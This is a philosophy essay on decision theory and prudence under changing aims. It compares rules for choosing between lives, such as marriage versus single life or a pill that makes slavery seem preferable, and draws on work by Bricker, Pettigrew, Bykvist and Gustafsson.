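In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce replies to the philosopher Andy Egan, who had offered cases of foreseeable regret as counterexamples to causal decision theory. Joyce thinks Egan has his agents commit before they have processed all the available information about what their acts would cause, and that once they have processed it, they can rationally choose something they know they will regret. Processing the information first is good advice for the traveller, who shouldn't rush to Aleppo on her first estimate, because her own leaning is evidence about the book and so about what going there would cause. But the woman already knows what marrying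 would cause, including the change in her standards. As she deliberates, she learns more about which act she is likely to choose, but nothing more about what either act would cause.

### Supposing each act done

If the woman marries, she will certainly have a wife's aims, however unlikely she thought marriage was beforehand. She can therefore suppose that she marries and score that life by the aims she would then have, which gives 4. Doing the same for staying single gives 5, so staying single scores higher, and the calculation doesn't use p. For the philosopher, the same procedure gives 9 for Wyoming and 4 for New York. This is the matched rule, and neither of them has to predict their own choice to use it.

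Evidential decision theory similarly removes p from the predictor cases. As Fusco notes, it assigns a value of 15 to the bus trip and 10 to staying. In the Damascus case, it assigns both cities a value of about 0, because the traveller should expect to find Death wherever she goes.

Causal theorists object to doing this in the predictor cases. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow explains why with an example of two boxes, Lefty and Righty, which have the same contents. Each contains $100 if an infallible predictor foresaw that you would take Lefty, and $10 if he foresaw that you would take Righty. Learning that you had taken Lefty would be better news, so an evidential theorist would pay up to $90 to take it. But a friend who could see into the boxes would think you were wasting your money, since you could have taken the same amount from Righty for free. Gallow thinks we make this mistake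 because we confuse control over what to believe with control over what is the case.

The marriage case involves no such confusion. Marrying really would change the woman's standards, and a friend who knew all about her would agree. A wife's aims follow whether she supposes that she *brings about* the marriage or that she *learns* of it. So the causal theorist's reason for keeping p in the traveller's calculation doesn't apply to hers. The expected-aims rule still keeps p, by holding the probabilities of her later aims fixed while she compares the two options, as if those aims were already settled, like the entry in Death's book.

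A defender of the rule could reply that the woman's aims are the standard for judging the outcomes, not one of the outcomes. To compare two lives, she needs one standard for both, and the average gives her one. That is a fair point against scoring each life by different aims, but the average matches neither set of aims she could end up with, and it changes whenever she leans toward one life or the other.

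### Can she predict her own choice?

All of these calculations assume that an agent who is still deciding can assign a probability to her taking an option. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn both denied this. If they were right, the expected-aims rule would have no p to use.

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) discusses a related view, descended from Kant, that predicting and deciding belong to different "standpoints". On this view, you can't sensibly make a decision about part of your future from the same standpoint from which you regard it as certain. She agrees that predicting and deciding are distinct. When you predict that you will lose a match, you rely on evidence that your opponent is better, but when you decide to lose it, you rely on what you think counts in favour of losing. Predicting something also doesn't amount to deciding on it. In her example, neuroscientists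 have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but you still have to make the decision if you are to go intentionally.

But Hieronymi denies that predicting your decision stops you from making it. Her opponents reason that a decision needs an open future and that a certain future isn't open. She replies that the future only has to be open in the sense that it depends on your decision, which has little to do with how certain it is. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal and nothing you do affects the odds, the outcome is uncertain but isn't up to you. If you are sure that you will marry your partner because you are sure that you will decide to, whether you marry is still up to you.

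An opponent might say that you are sure only because you have in effect already decided. Hieronymi answers with a case in which the confidence comes from someone else. Your best friend is certain that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement, though you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you don't need to set her prediction aside. If anything, you become more convinced that she knows you well.

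In her examples, people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do, and the philosopher could be in that position under the expected-aims rule. If a friend convinces him that he will go to Wyoming, his confidence is above a third, so the rule favours going. The woman couldn't be in that position, because if a friend convinces her that she will marry, the rule favours staying single. If she then starts to lean towards staying single, she has reason to doubt her friend. She can have some confidence that she will marry, but she can't stay nearly certain of it while she follows the rule.

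Even if p exists, it may not be relevant to what she ought to do. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White (2020) argues that some predictions about one's own free actions are relevant. Because we are imperfect, he argues, we have a responsibility to manage ourselves, and that seems to require taking account of the ways we are likely to go wrong. Someone who knows that he always puts off writing reviews has a reason not to promise one, and he uses a prediction about a later choice to make an earlier one. Under the expected-aims rule, the woman would use a prediction about whether she will marry to decide whether to marry, and White's argument gives her no reason to do that.

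## Do these results count against a rule?

Bricker rejected the single-standard rule because he thought that an agent couldn't use it when she had to act, and that it counted some lives as prudent when they plainly weren't. Other philosophers have asked more generally whether a theory can leave someone with no right option, and whether doing an act can change whether it is right. These questions arise for many theories of what people ought to do, so a rule about changing aims may share its problems with well-regarded theories.

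### Can the agent use the rule?

Bricker's first objection is that an agent whose possible later selves disagree can't yet know whose aims to use. She also can't look for a ranking that both later selves would accept, because the single-standard rule doesn't supply one.

A defender of the rule could point out that Bricker doesn't expect much guidance from his own theory either, since he admits that an agent could apply it when acting only if she were extraordinarily knowledgeable about her life. But his theory is hard to apply because people know too little about their lives, whereas the woman considering marriage may already know everything about both lives except which one she will lead, and finding that out wouldn't help her choose.

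A better reply is that she doesn't need to find it out. Both of the rule's tests are conditional, so she can work through them in advance and then do an act that passes. When her possible later selves agree, exactly one act passes, leaving ties aside. The rule also gives an answer for the philosopher with the Wyoming offer. He may do either, and many sensible rules permit more than one option.

His permission differs from the permission we have in a tie, though. If I am indifferent between two jobs, a small pay rise in one should settle the matter. Suppose the taxi company offers the philosopher a bonus that adds one point to New York by either set of aims. Wyoming now beats New York by 9 to 4 if he goes, and New York beats Wyoming by 5 to 1 if he stays, so the rule still permits both. The bonus would have to add more than six points before going to Wyoming became wrong. He can use the rule,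 but it permits either choice in the kind of case where he would most like advice.

The expected-aims rule gives more definite advice, but the advice can be hard to follow. If the woman considering marriage becomes confident enough that she will choose one option, the rule recommends the other. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a similar difficulty for causal decision theory, where a plan may maximise expected utility only if you believe that you won't choose it.

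### Can every option be wrong?

The single-standard rule permits the woman neither to marry nor to stay single. In *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, Gustafsson (2019) argues that theories shouldn't do this. Whenever someone has a finite number of options, he argues, there should be at least one that wouldn't be wrong if she took it. He calls this the Principle of Satisfiability. One reason he gives, which he credits to Bykvist, is that a theory can't guide people who are unable to comply with it.

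The restriction to finite choices matters. Suppose someone may name any whole number and will receive that many pounds. She could always have named a higher number, and Gustafsson grants that in situations like this it is arguably plausible that every act would be wrong. A defender of the single-standard rule could say the same about marriage, since each option there also loses to another. But the woman naming a number can see that a million is a better answer than ten, while the woman considering marriage can't use the single-standard rule to work out which of her two options would be the worse mistake.

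We could try to repair the rule by having her choose the smaller mistake. As a wife, she would prefer single life by 2 points, and as a single woman she would prefer marriage by 3, so she would marry. This gives her an answer, but it requires comparing the strength of two possible later selves' preferences, which the original rule did not. It also leads her to a life she will score at 4 instead of one she would score at 5. Someone who favours this repair has to explain why a smaller regret matters more than a life she likes better.

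Another defence is that more familiar theories have the same fault. Gustafsson's own target is objective act consequentialism, on which an act is right if no available alternative would have a better outcome. In his example, you can become an investment banker or a voluntary worker. You are selfish, so you will choose banking and do little good with the money. You would do more good as a volunteer, which makes banking wrong. But if you had chosen to volunteer, you would already have been less selfish, and would have done even more good by becoming a banker and using the money well. Volunteering would therefore have been wrong too.

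| Life | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Selfish banker | 1 |
| Volunteer | 2 |
| Generous banker | 3 |

Everyone can agree on these values, and the choice doesn't change anyone's aims. The difficulty comes from supposing that a person who chose differently would have been slightly different beforehand. The same supposition could cause a problem for the matched rule, which also evaluates acts by what would happen if the agent did them.

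This is only a limited defence of the single-standard rule. Gustafsson presents his case as a problem for consequentialism, not as a reason to tolerate dilemmas. His case also depends on a disputed claim about what would have been true if you had chosen otherwise. One could reply that we should hold your character fixed up to the moment of choice, which would leave the generous banker out of the comparison. Gustafsson answers that you would then be choosing against your own judgement, which is a poor basis for assessing the option. The marriage case doesn't depend on this dispute, because the woman is exactly the same person before either choice and both options are still wrong.

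Redescribing her situation doesn't solve her problem either. Someone might suggest that the woman who marries and the woman who stays single face different choices, because they have different standards, and that each choice includes a right option. For the woman who marries, the right option would be staying single. Gustafsson considers and rejects a reply of this form on behalf of consequentialism. If the woman who marries stayed single instead, she would be in the other situation, where staying single is wrong.

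I think the dilemma is a serious fault in a rule meant to help someone choose, but it is less damaging if we use the rule only to assess lives afterwards. It may be true that, whichever life this woman leads, she will be able to say that the other would have suited her better.

### Can doing an act make it right?

Many people also find it strange that whether an act is right should depend on whether somebody does it. The philosopher Erik Carlson ruled this out in *Consequentialism Reconsidered* (1995). Gustafsson takes from him the principle of normative invariance: if an agent can do an act, whether it is right or wrong doesn't depend on which of her available acts she does.

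Whether the single-standard rule conflicts with it depends on whether we test each act by the aims that act would lead to or judge all the acts by the aims the agent actually ends up with.

| | Testing each act by the aims it would lead to | Judging all acts by the aims the agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming or New York | Both are right | Only the one he chooses is right |
| Marriage or single life | Both are wrong | Only the one she doesn't choose is right |

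Only the right-hand column violates invariance. In the bottom row, Gustafsson calls the situation a prohibition dilemma if every available act is wrong, and a variance dilemma if some act isn't wrong but every act would be wrong if the agent did it.

In *Violations of Normative Invariance*, Bykvist (2007) argues that this dependence looks paradoxical but isn't paradoxical in itself. Gustafsson similarly thinks that violations of invariance needn't be very worrying as long as the agent can still comply. The Wyoming case supports them, because any choice the philosopher makes will be right, and the philosopher knows this in advance. The woman's case is surely troubling more because she has no way to choose rightly than because the verdicts change with her choice.

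A narrower principle separates the two cases in another way. Spencer (2021), in *The procreative asymmetry and the impossibility of elusive permission*, argues that an option that would be permissible if chosen can still be impermissible, but an option that would be impermissible if chosen can't be permissible. He is writing about the ethics of having children, where many people think it is wrong to create a child who will be miserable, but not wrong to decline to create a child who would be happy. One explanation is that only the interests of actual people count, so declining to create a happy child wrongs nobody.

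In its simplest form, this explanation seems to make creating the miserable child permissible as long as nobody does it, because there is then no actual person whose interests count against creating her. Creating her becomes impermissible as soon as somebody does it. Such a permission is useless, and Spencer's principle rules out permissions of this kind.

Now suppose we judge people by the aims they end up with. It was then wrong for the taxi driver to move to Wyoming, but it would have been right if he had moved. Spencer's principle allows this. It forbids the wife's case, in which staying single was right but would have been wrong if she had stayed single.

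A rule can also violate Spencer's principle in cases where it doesn't violate Gustafsson's. Suppose someone is choosing between three jobs. If she takes the first, she will most want the second; if she takes the second, she will most want the third; and if she takes the third, she will be content with it. She can comply with the rule by taking the third. But if she takes the first and we judge by the aims she then has, the second job was the right choice, even though it would have been wrong if she had taken it. A friend who told her that the second job was right would be giving her bad advice. Testing each act by the aims it would lead to avoids this problem, because only the third job passes. A defender of the single-standard rule therefore has good reason to apply it this way, although the rule still leaves the woman considering marriage with no right option.

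The expected-aims rule can make each act wrong if it is done, as in the banker case, even though the rule seems to respect invariance because it uses the confidence an agent has before she acts. Suppose the woman is 55% confident that she will marry. Marrying scores 5.8 and staying single 5.55, so she ought to marry whether or not she does. She stays single, which is therefore wrong. Suppose also that she would have married only if she had been slightly keener beforehand, and so 65% confident. Marrying would then have scored 5.4 and staying single 5.65, so marrying would have been wrong too.

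### A pill that makes slavery prudent

Bricker's other objection would stand even if every agent knew exactly what she was going to do. He imagines someone who, at the beginning of his life, can take a pill that will make him the willing slave of a wicked master. He will never exercise his free will again. His life will be miserable, and he will give it a negative score by his own lifetime aims. But the pill will also make him always prefer what actually happens to anything that could have happened instead. If he refuses it, his life will have a positive score by the aims he has in that life.

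Bricker gives no numbers, but these fit his description:

| | His score for slavery | His score for freedom |
|---|---|---|
| If he takes the pill | −10 | −20 |
| If he refuses it | −30 | 20 |

The slave who took the pill dislikes his life, but he thinks freedom would have been worse. He rates slavery at −10 and freedom at −20, so taking the pill is right under the single-standard rule. Refusing it is also right, because he would then rate freedom at 20 and slavery at −30. The rule therefore permits slavery without requiring it, which a defender might find reassuring, but it still treats the two choices as equally right. The result is worse if we judge him by the aims he ends up with, because the slave would then have been wrong to refuse the pill.

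The result depends on when the man chooses. If he had the free man's aims for the first half of his life and then took the pill, those aims would get half the weight. Slavery would average −20 and freedom 0 even in the life where he took it, so taking the pill would be wrong. Bricker puts the choice at the start, so the man has no earlier aims that could count against the pill.

One could reply that the slave's preferences shouldn't count because a drug produced them. Bykvist notes that on theories that base a person's good on what she wants, only wants that are rational, self-regarding, autonomous and authentic commonly count. The slave's preference for whatever is actual would probably not qualify. But Bricker also imagines a race of people born with the same bias, without any drug, so that each prefers the life he leads to any other he might have led. Under the single-standard rule, none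 of them could be imprudent, however badly he managed his affairs. We could call the inborn bias irrational too, but we would then need to explain why it is irrational to prefer one's actual life, without disqualifying the preferences of every ordinary person who has grown attached to hers.

Another repair is to require that the agent also like the life he chooses. The slave scores his life at −10, so the rule would now forbid taking the pill. But a slightly stronger pill might lead him to score slavery at 1 and freedom at 0. The rule would permit taking that pill, even though he could have had a life that he would score at 20.

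The extra requirement can also create dilemmas. Bykvist describes someone who prefers the first of two lives whichever she leads. If she leads the first, she scores it 0 and the second −2. If she leads the second, she scores the first 8 and the second 6. Under the single-standard rule, only the first life is right. But the added requirement rules that life out, because she would be neutral about it while leading it. She is left with no right option, even though her possible later selves agree that the first life is better.

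The expected-aims rule does better at first. If p is the man's confidence that he will take the pill, taking it beats refusing when 10p > 50(1 − p), which means p > 5/6. By this rule, he should refuse the pill unless he is already almost sure that he will take it.

Strengthening the bias makes this worse. If the slave would score freedom at −510 instead of −20, and everything else stays the same, taking the pill beats refusing it whenever his confidence is above about 9%. His life as a slave is no better, and the pill is easier to justify only because it would make him more hostile to freedom.

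I find this the most persuasive objection to the single-standard rule. A defender can accept the rule's double approval in the Wyoming case, because the philosopher in Wyoming is satisfied with his life. The slave is not satisfied with his, and his only ground for calling his choice prudent is that he would have hated the alternative more.

### Is decision dependence itself a mistake?

A simpler objection to the expected-aims rule is that what a person ought to do can never depend on what she thinks she will do. This would rule out far more than the expected-aims rule. Hare and Hedden's definition of decision dependence doesn't mention changing aims, and it also covers causal decision theory's advice to the traveller in the Damascus case. Fusco recognises this, and she uses the consequences of decision dependence in defending causal decision theory against a challenge from the philosopher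 Adam Elga.

Anyone who makes this objection must therefore also reject causal decision theory. Some philosophers will accept this, but they need an argument about prediction and causation, not about lifetime aims in particular. One could also accept decision dependence in the traveller's case, where her leanings are evidence about Death's book, but reject it in the woman's case, where her leanings are evidence only about herself.

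Other critics object to particular verdicts. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) discusses an argument by Spencer and Ian Wells about unstable choices that include a safe option. To add such an option to the Damascus case, suppose an innkeeper offers to hide the traveller from Death, at a price that would reduce the value of surviving from 10 to 4. If she thinks the book is equally likely to name either city, each city has an expected value of 5, so a causal theorist would seem to have to tell her to refuse the offer. But Death will almost certainly be waiting in whichever city she chooses. Spencer and Wells think the rational choice in cases like this is the safe option.

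Solomon replies that causal decision theory favours the risky option only if the agent is neutral about risk. A causal theorist who allows for risk aversion can recommend the inn, while one who thinks risk aversion is irrational can reject the intuition that the traveller should choose the inn. Either way, the expected values of the two cities still depend on where she thinks she is going.

The same kind of objection applies to the expected-aims rule. Suppose the woman considering marriage could also enter a civil partnership, which she would score at 5.5 whatever aims she came to have. If she is 60% confident that she will marry and 40% confident that she will stay single, marrying and staying single each score 5.6, so the rule ranks both above the partnership. Yet she will score her life at 4 if she marries and at 5 if she stays single.

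If she were averse enough to risk, she would choose the partnership, because its score is certain and the other options' scores are averages of different numbers. But the problem with marriage here is that its average is raised by an 8 she has no chance of giving it if she is married, which isn't really a matter of risk. The traveller, by contrast, has a small chance of reaching a city and finding that Death has gone to the other one, which would be worth 10 to her.

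## Does scoring each life by the aims held in it solve the problem?

The *matched rule*, which Bricker adopts as his Analysis 2, scores each life by the lifetime aims the agent would have in that life. It compares U_a(a) with U_b(b), and an option is right if no alternative scores higher. The rule therefore needs a common scale for the aims of different possible later selves.

The rule settles four cases in which the single-standard rule approved both options or neither:

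| Choice | Score of the first life by its own aims | Score of the second life by its own aims | Matched rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage or single life | 4 | 5 | Stay single |
| Writing the novel or not | 3 | 4 | Don't write it |
| Wyoming or New York | 9 | 4 | Go to Wyoming |
| The slavery pill or freedom | −10 | 20 | Refuse the pill |

With a finite number of options, at least one always has the top score, and the scores don't depend on what the agent does or expects to do. The rule also works in the case of the three jobs, where every choice was wrong. If we score each ranking 3, 2 and 1, every job scores 2 on the ranking the woman would have if she took it, so she may take any of them.

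Bricker prefers this rule mainly because all of an agent's possible later selves can agree on the ranking it gives. The taxi driver can't stand the idea of Wyoming, but he can accept, without wanting that life himself, that the philosopher there would be far more satisfied than he is. Under the matched rule, both men compare 9 with 4, whereas under the single-standard rule they compare different pairs of numbers and can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

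These scores use only the aims each person has after choosing. Suppose the woman considering marriage currently scores marriage at 9 and single life at 5. If her present aims get more than a fifth of the weight, marriage scores higher overall, and at equal weights it leads by 6.5 to 5. The philosopher's present dislike of Wyoming narrows its lead, but at equal weights it still scores higher, by 5 to 4, so he should still go.

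### Why average a life's scores instead of adding them?

Bricker averages the scores because adding them favours the extra year of decline that the man with cancer never wanted. Bricker notes that the choice between adding and averaging makes no difference under the single-standard rule, which scores both lives by the same years of aims. If the man lives to fifty-one, the longer life totals 51 × 100 and the shorter one 51 × 101. If he dies at fifty, they total 50 × 100 and 50 × 101, so the shorter life wins either way. The matched rule scores one life by fifty-one years of aims and the other by fifty, so the number of years can distort the comparison when the scores are added.

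Averaging can already give credit for living longer, because each year's score is a judgement of the whole life. A man who wants to reach ninety, for example, will score longer lives more highly.

Averaging can still go wrong if a person's aims change late in life. Suppose that for fifty years a man scores living to fifty-one at 91 and dying at fifty at 90. In his last year he becomes much harder to please, and scores the longer life at 30 and the shorter one at 10. He prefers the longer life at every moment of either life. Yet the longer life averages about 89.8 and the shorter one averages 90, so the matched rule favours dying at fifty.

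### The complacency pill

Bricker tests his rule on a pill that would make someone completely satisfied with his life, whatever happened in it. Someone who would always find this artificial contentment abhorrent if he refused the pill would still be better satisfied with his life if he took it. The matched rule seems to recommend taking it, for the same reason that it recommends Wyoming.

One remedy would be to have each of his possible later selves score every life, then add up the scores each life receives. Suppose the contented man would score both lives at 15, while the man who refused the drug would score his own life at 10 and the drugged life at −20. The drugged life then totals −5 and the ordinary life 25. Bricker calls this proposal Analysis 0. With two options, it gives the same ranking as the expected-aims rule for someone who thinks each choice equally likely.

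He rejects it because it would also let his worst possible selves judge his actual life. He writes that his counterparts, "taken all together, form a pretty shabby lot," since for every mistake he could have made, one of them made it.

Bricker answers that a sharp enough break in a person's preferences amounts to death. Taking the pill would then be a kind of suicide, and the satisfied man afterwards would be somebody else. This keeps the rule intact but makes it depend on a disputed view of personal identity. It also helps less if the pill works slowly, because the man could become just as complacent over thirty years without any sharp break. Bricker suspects that identity comes in degrees, and says that a full theory would have to include them in the calculation.

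### Pettigrew's formula

Bricker's rule for whole lives doesn't determine which act is prudent when one act leaves several lives open. In that case, he says, the prudent act is the one that keeps the best available life within reach. Suppose the philosopher would score his life at 9 if he settled in Wyoming, but only at 2 if he gave up after one winter. Going is prudent by this test because he *could* settle, even if he is almost certain to give up.

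Pettigrew avoids this by bringing in probabilities. On his Aggregate Utility Solution, an agent should choose the option a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ_s P_a(s) × [α_s,1 U_s,1(a) + α_s,2 U_s,2(a) + … + α_s,n U_s,n(a)].

- s is a state, which specifies how the world goes and what utilities she has at each time in it.
- P_a(s) is how likely she now thinks that state is, supposing that she does a.
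- U_s,i(a) is the utility that she assigns, at time i in state s, to doing a in that state.
- α_s,i is the weight she gives to herself at that time. The weights in each state are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

She averages her successive scores for each state, multiplies each average by the state's probability, and adds the results. This formula is a version of the matched rule because she uses the utilities she has in a state to score only what happens in that state. Unlike the expected-aims rule, it doesn't require her to predict what she will choose, since each probability assumes that she has chosen the option.

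Pettigrew applies it to Aneri with a second set of numbers. She scores police work at 3 now and would score it at 10 as an officer. She scores conservation at 5 now and would still score it at 5 if she chose it. If her past aims get no weight and her present aims get a weight of α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α), which is more than conservation's 5 when α is below 5/7. Pettigrew also supposes that as an officer she would score conservation at 1, but the calculation doesn't use this number, so the result would be the same if it were 100.

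The formula combines the wants of all her selves but uses only her present beliefs. Pettigrew explains this by comparing a person to a corporation, with the present self as its current chief executive. All the selves want accurate beliefs, so none of them can complain if the present self relies on her own best estimate after taking account of theirs. But they could complain if she considered only her own wants.

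Pettigrew worries that the result can depend on how finely the chooser describes the possibilities. In his example, he is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie, and what he values in her will change as he learns whether she is an introvert or an extrovert. Adopting scores 2 if he ignores her temperament but 0 if he includes it, and not adopting scores 1 either way. His solution is to include every detail that any of his past, present or possible later selves would care about. But the example mistakenly gives a one-in-three chance that he becomes certain of Sophie's temperament and is wrong, which conflicts with his other probabilities. Once we correct this, adopting scores 2 on both descriptions. The worry remains for other cases, such as those in which the weights depend on how things turn out.

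### Should feelings about a life never led count?

Bykvist arrives at a similar rule by asking which life would be better for a person. He uses examples to defend his view that a person's feelings about a life she never leads are irrelevant. Suppose she would score both of two lives at −20 if she led the first, and both at 20 if she led the second. If we add the scores her two possible later selves would give each life, both lives total zero. But she would detest the first life if she led it and love the second if she led that, and it's hard to see why hatred she would feel only if she led the first should count against the second.

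Letting other possible selves judge a life also makes the result depend on which further lives are available. Bykvist gives an example with three:

| | Her score for the first life | Her score for the second life |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads the first | 0 | 20 |
| If she leads the second | 0 | 20 |
| If she leads the third | 50 | 5 |

The second life is ahead by 40 to 0 without the third row. Adding that row puts the first life ahead by 50 to 45, although she would feel nothing for the first life while leading it and would love the second. The matched rule compares 0 with 20 whether or not the row is included.

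These examples show why the wants of someone who never exists shouldn't affect a life's score. But if the woman marries, the wife who wishes she were single does exist, and the matched rule still counts that wish only to the extent that it lowers her score for her own life.

### Choosing the book that no later self prefers

One of Pettigrew's own examples shows how strange the results can be. He can read a story about two friends or one about a large circle of them. The first would cheer him up by reminding him of his closest friendship, but he would then wish he had read about a wider circle. The second would get him down, because his own large group has scattered, but he would think that the first would have brought him even lower. At the moment he is indifferent between them. He gives no numbers, but these fit:

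| | Tale of two friends | Tale of the large group |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 5 |
| After reading about two friends | 8 | 9 |
| After reading about the large group | 1 | 3 |

The matched rule compares 8 with 3 and favours the two friends. His present indifference can't change this, since any average of 5 and 8 is at least as high as any average of 5 and 3. But he would prefer the large group whichever book he read, and he never prefers the two friends. The single-standard rule favours the large group, and so does the expected-aims rule, however confident he is that he will choose either book. His later selves rank the books the same way, so he didn't need the matched rule to settle a conflict between them.

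Pettigrew accepts this result and thinks it only looks paradoxical. He distinguishes between thinking afterwards that you should have chosen differently and merely preferring the outcome of a different choice. A rule that led you to think you should have chosen differently would be paradoxical, and decision theorists try to exclude such choices by requiring ratifiability. But when he looks back after reading about the two friends, the formula still ranks the choice he made higher, so he can wish for the other outcome without concluding that he chose wrongly.

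He supports this with a case about two pills that change his tastes. Pill A makes him love both lemon sorbet and dark chocolate ice cream, but the ice cream more. Pill B makes him hate both, but the ice cream slightly less. A cafeteria offers either Pill A followed by the sorbet or Pill B followed by the ice cream. He will prefer the ice cream whichever menu he orders, but he should obviously order the first, because he will love what he eats.

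But the menus differ from the books in an important way. After taking Pill A, he wants the chocolate as it would taste to him *then*. The other menu would have given him Pill B along with an ice cream that he hated. He presumably prefers his own complete meal to that one. His wish for chocolate is like Bricker's wish for dessert, which lapses if he won't want it when it comes. Before he takes either pill, he also wants to enjoy his dinner, so even the present-aim rule favours the first menu. The case would match the books only if he preferred a meal that he knew he would have hated, and then the answer would be less obvious.

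People's ideals can create a closer match. Suppose a writer is choosing between a comic novel and a tragedy. If she writes the comedy, her standards will relax, and she will score it 8 and the tragedy she could have written 9. If she writes the tragedy, her standards will become severe, and she will score it 3 and the comedy 1. After writing the comedy, she will know that the tragedy would have left her dissatisfied, but she will still wish she had written it because she will think it would have been the better book.

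The matched rule favours the comedy by 8 to 3, although she would think more highly of the tragedy whichever she wrote. Much of that gap comes from her being a more lenient judge after writing the comedy. A defender of the rule can reply that it still matters whether she thinks well of her own life. That is a good reason to think her life would go better for her if she wrote the comedy, but she might reasonably care more about the book.

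This is a bigger problem for Pettigrew than for Bricker. Bricker says he isn't concerned with whether it is rational to be prudent, so he can call the comedy the prudent choice and leave open whether she should write it. But Pettigrew's formula is supposed to determine what it is rational for her to choose.

### When "good for you" and "better for you" disagree

Bykvist has an argument for overruling such preferences that doesn't depend on pills or tastes. It uses the person who prefers the first of two lives whichever she leads. She scores them 0 and −2 if she leads the first, and 8 and 6 if she leads the second. Two principles about her good both seem plausible:

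- A life is good for her if, and only if, she would like it while leading it.
- If she would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, it is better for her than the other.

By the first principle, the second life is good for her, with a score of 6, and the first isn't, with a score of 0. A life that is good for her can't be worse than one that isn't, so the second life must be better. But by the second principle, the first life is better. This conflict can't arise if her aims stay the same, because a life she likes never scores below one she is neutral about when both are scored by the same aims.

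Bykvist (2010), in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, keeps the first principle and gives up the second, which he calls Dominance. He concludes that a life can be better for you even if you wouldn't rank it higher while leading it.

This argument is strongest when the person would like one life and not the other. It doesn't show which life is better for the writer if both 8 and 3 count as liking her life, because the first principle then implies only that both lives are good for her. To conclude that the comedy is better for her, we must also accept that the more she would like a life, the better it is for her, even when her standards differ. Bykvist accepts this, but it doesn't follow from the contradiction alone.

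In *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'* (McKerlie 2007), Dennis McKerlie agrees that prudence favours creating the later self with the higher well-being. But he questions how Bykvist treats a marriage version of the example. A man would prefer being married whether or not he married, but he would hate his life as a husband and love his life as a bachelor. Bykvist thinks it obvious that he should stay single. McKerlie suggests that Bykvist may think this because he assumes that comparative preferences have no weight at all against liking or disliking a life.

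Bykvist credits McKerlie with several proposals, one of which is to deduct something from a life's score for regret. For example, someone might be satisfied with his career but deeply regret never having written a book that expressed his best ideas. Bykvist replies that a person's score for his whole life already includes how he feels about having that regret, so a deduction would count it twice. The deduction could also be absurdly large. If a woman scores her own life at 20 and some blissful life at 100, subtracting the difference leaves her at −60, even if nobody could have given her the blissful life.

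Another suggestion is that frustrated preferences are bad for a person, whether or not she feels regret. But someone living the life she likes best also prefers her second choice to her third, and gets neither. Bykvist doesn't think this makes her worse off, because "the absence of a good does not make a bad".

A more modest proposal, using preferences only to break ties, leads to the same cycle as Dominance. Suppose someone scores two lives 5 and 2 if she leads the first, and 10 and 5 if she leads the second. The matched rule gives each life 5, but she prefers the first whichever she leads. Letting that preference break the tie seems harmless here. But the three jobs also tie, at 2 each, and breaking those ties in pairs puts A above B, B above C and C above A.

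### Changing aims within one life

Lifetime aims combine wants from different times, so the matched rule also needs an account of how those wants contribute to a life. In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist (2022) discusses Nagel's example of someone who has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age, and prefers each while living it. Bykvist supposes that when young she scores youth at 4 and old age at 1, and when old she scores youth at 1 and old age at 2. He compares the scores she gives each period while living it, so youth was better for her, by 4 to 2. He calls this constraint diagonalism, because the relevant scores lie on the diagonal of a table.

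One reason he gives is that a time in someone's life can be good for her only if it engages her then. Another is that the comparison still works even if she was once too young to imagine old age and is now too old to remember her youth.

But Bykvist does take into account what a person wants for other times in her life. Suppose an author finishes her greatest work and falls into a coma, and the work is then published as she had hoped. Bykvist denies that this makes her time in the coma good for her, but he thinks it makes her life as a whole better. Wants about other times in a life differ from wants about other lives because the author actually had her hope and it was fulfilled, whereas a woman who stays single never has the wants she would have had as a wife. Bricker makes the same distinction, combining a person's aims across times but not across possible lives.

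Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that diagonalism runs two questions together. Her example is a woman who owns a watch when she is young and a ring when she is old, and who has feelings at both times about owning each:

| | Owning the watch when young | Owning the ring when old |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 |

Moreno measures how well off she is when young by adding across the first row, which gives 5. To measure how good owning the watch is for her over her whole life, we add down the first column, which gives 7. Both sums include numbers off the diagonal.

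Moreno thinks diagonalism appeals to us because many apparent wants about other times aren't really about those times. If I love grapes now but will dislike them when I'm old, I probably don't care whether my old self has any. When I say I want grapes, I mean only that I would enjoy some now. If the young woman's −5 is like that, it shouldn't count. But if she really minds that her old self will own a ring, Moreno sees no reason to leave the −5 out of how she is faring now.

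Bykvist objected that adding across rows can hide an obvious improvement. When young, someone might score her present at −2 and her future at 2. When old, she might score her present at 4 and her past at −4. Both rows total zero, although her score for the present rose from −2 to 4. Moreno replies that if those feelings are real, the young self's hope makes her hard years more bearable and the old self's memories spoil her good ones, so the totals are right.

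Her objection doesn't carry over directly to choices between lives, because the woman will really own the ring, whereas a wife who wishes she were single is thinking of a life that nobody leads. The objection could still affect the score of each life. The watch owner's life totals 17 if we count only the diagonal and 9 if we count all four numbers, whether we add by rows or by columns. Bykvist would give her wants about other times some weight in the life as a whole, but he leaves open how much. If another life totalled 12 by the aims she would have in it, that weight would decide which life she should choose.

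## What does it take to compare different possible later selves?

Under the matched rule, the woman considering marriage should stay single, because she would score her life at 4 as a wife and at 5 as a single woman. But rescaling the wife's scores can reverse this result without changing what she wants. If we double them, so that marriage gets 8 and single life 12, we compare 8 with 5, and the woman should marry. Adding 2 to both of the wife's original scores has the same effect.

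| Wife's scores for marriage and single life | Single-standard rule | Expected-aims rule | Matched rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | Neither is right | Marry if her confidence that she will is below 0.6 | Stay single |
| 8 and 12 (doubled) | Neither is right | Marry if it is below about 0.43 | Marry |
| 6 and 8 (2 added) | Neither is right | Marry if it is below 0.6 | Marry |

The single-standard rule only compares scores from the same possible later self, so changing one self's unit or zero point doesn't affect it. The expected-aims rule needs the two selves to share a unit but not a zero point, because adding 2 to both of the wife's scores raises both averages equally. The matched rule needs both, so it gives a stable answer only if we can say how much the wife wants things compared with the single woman.

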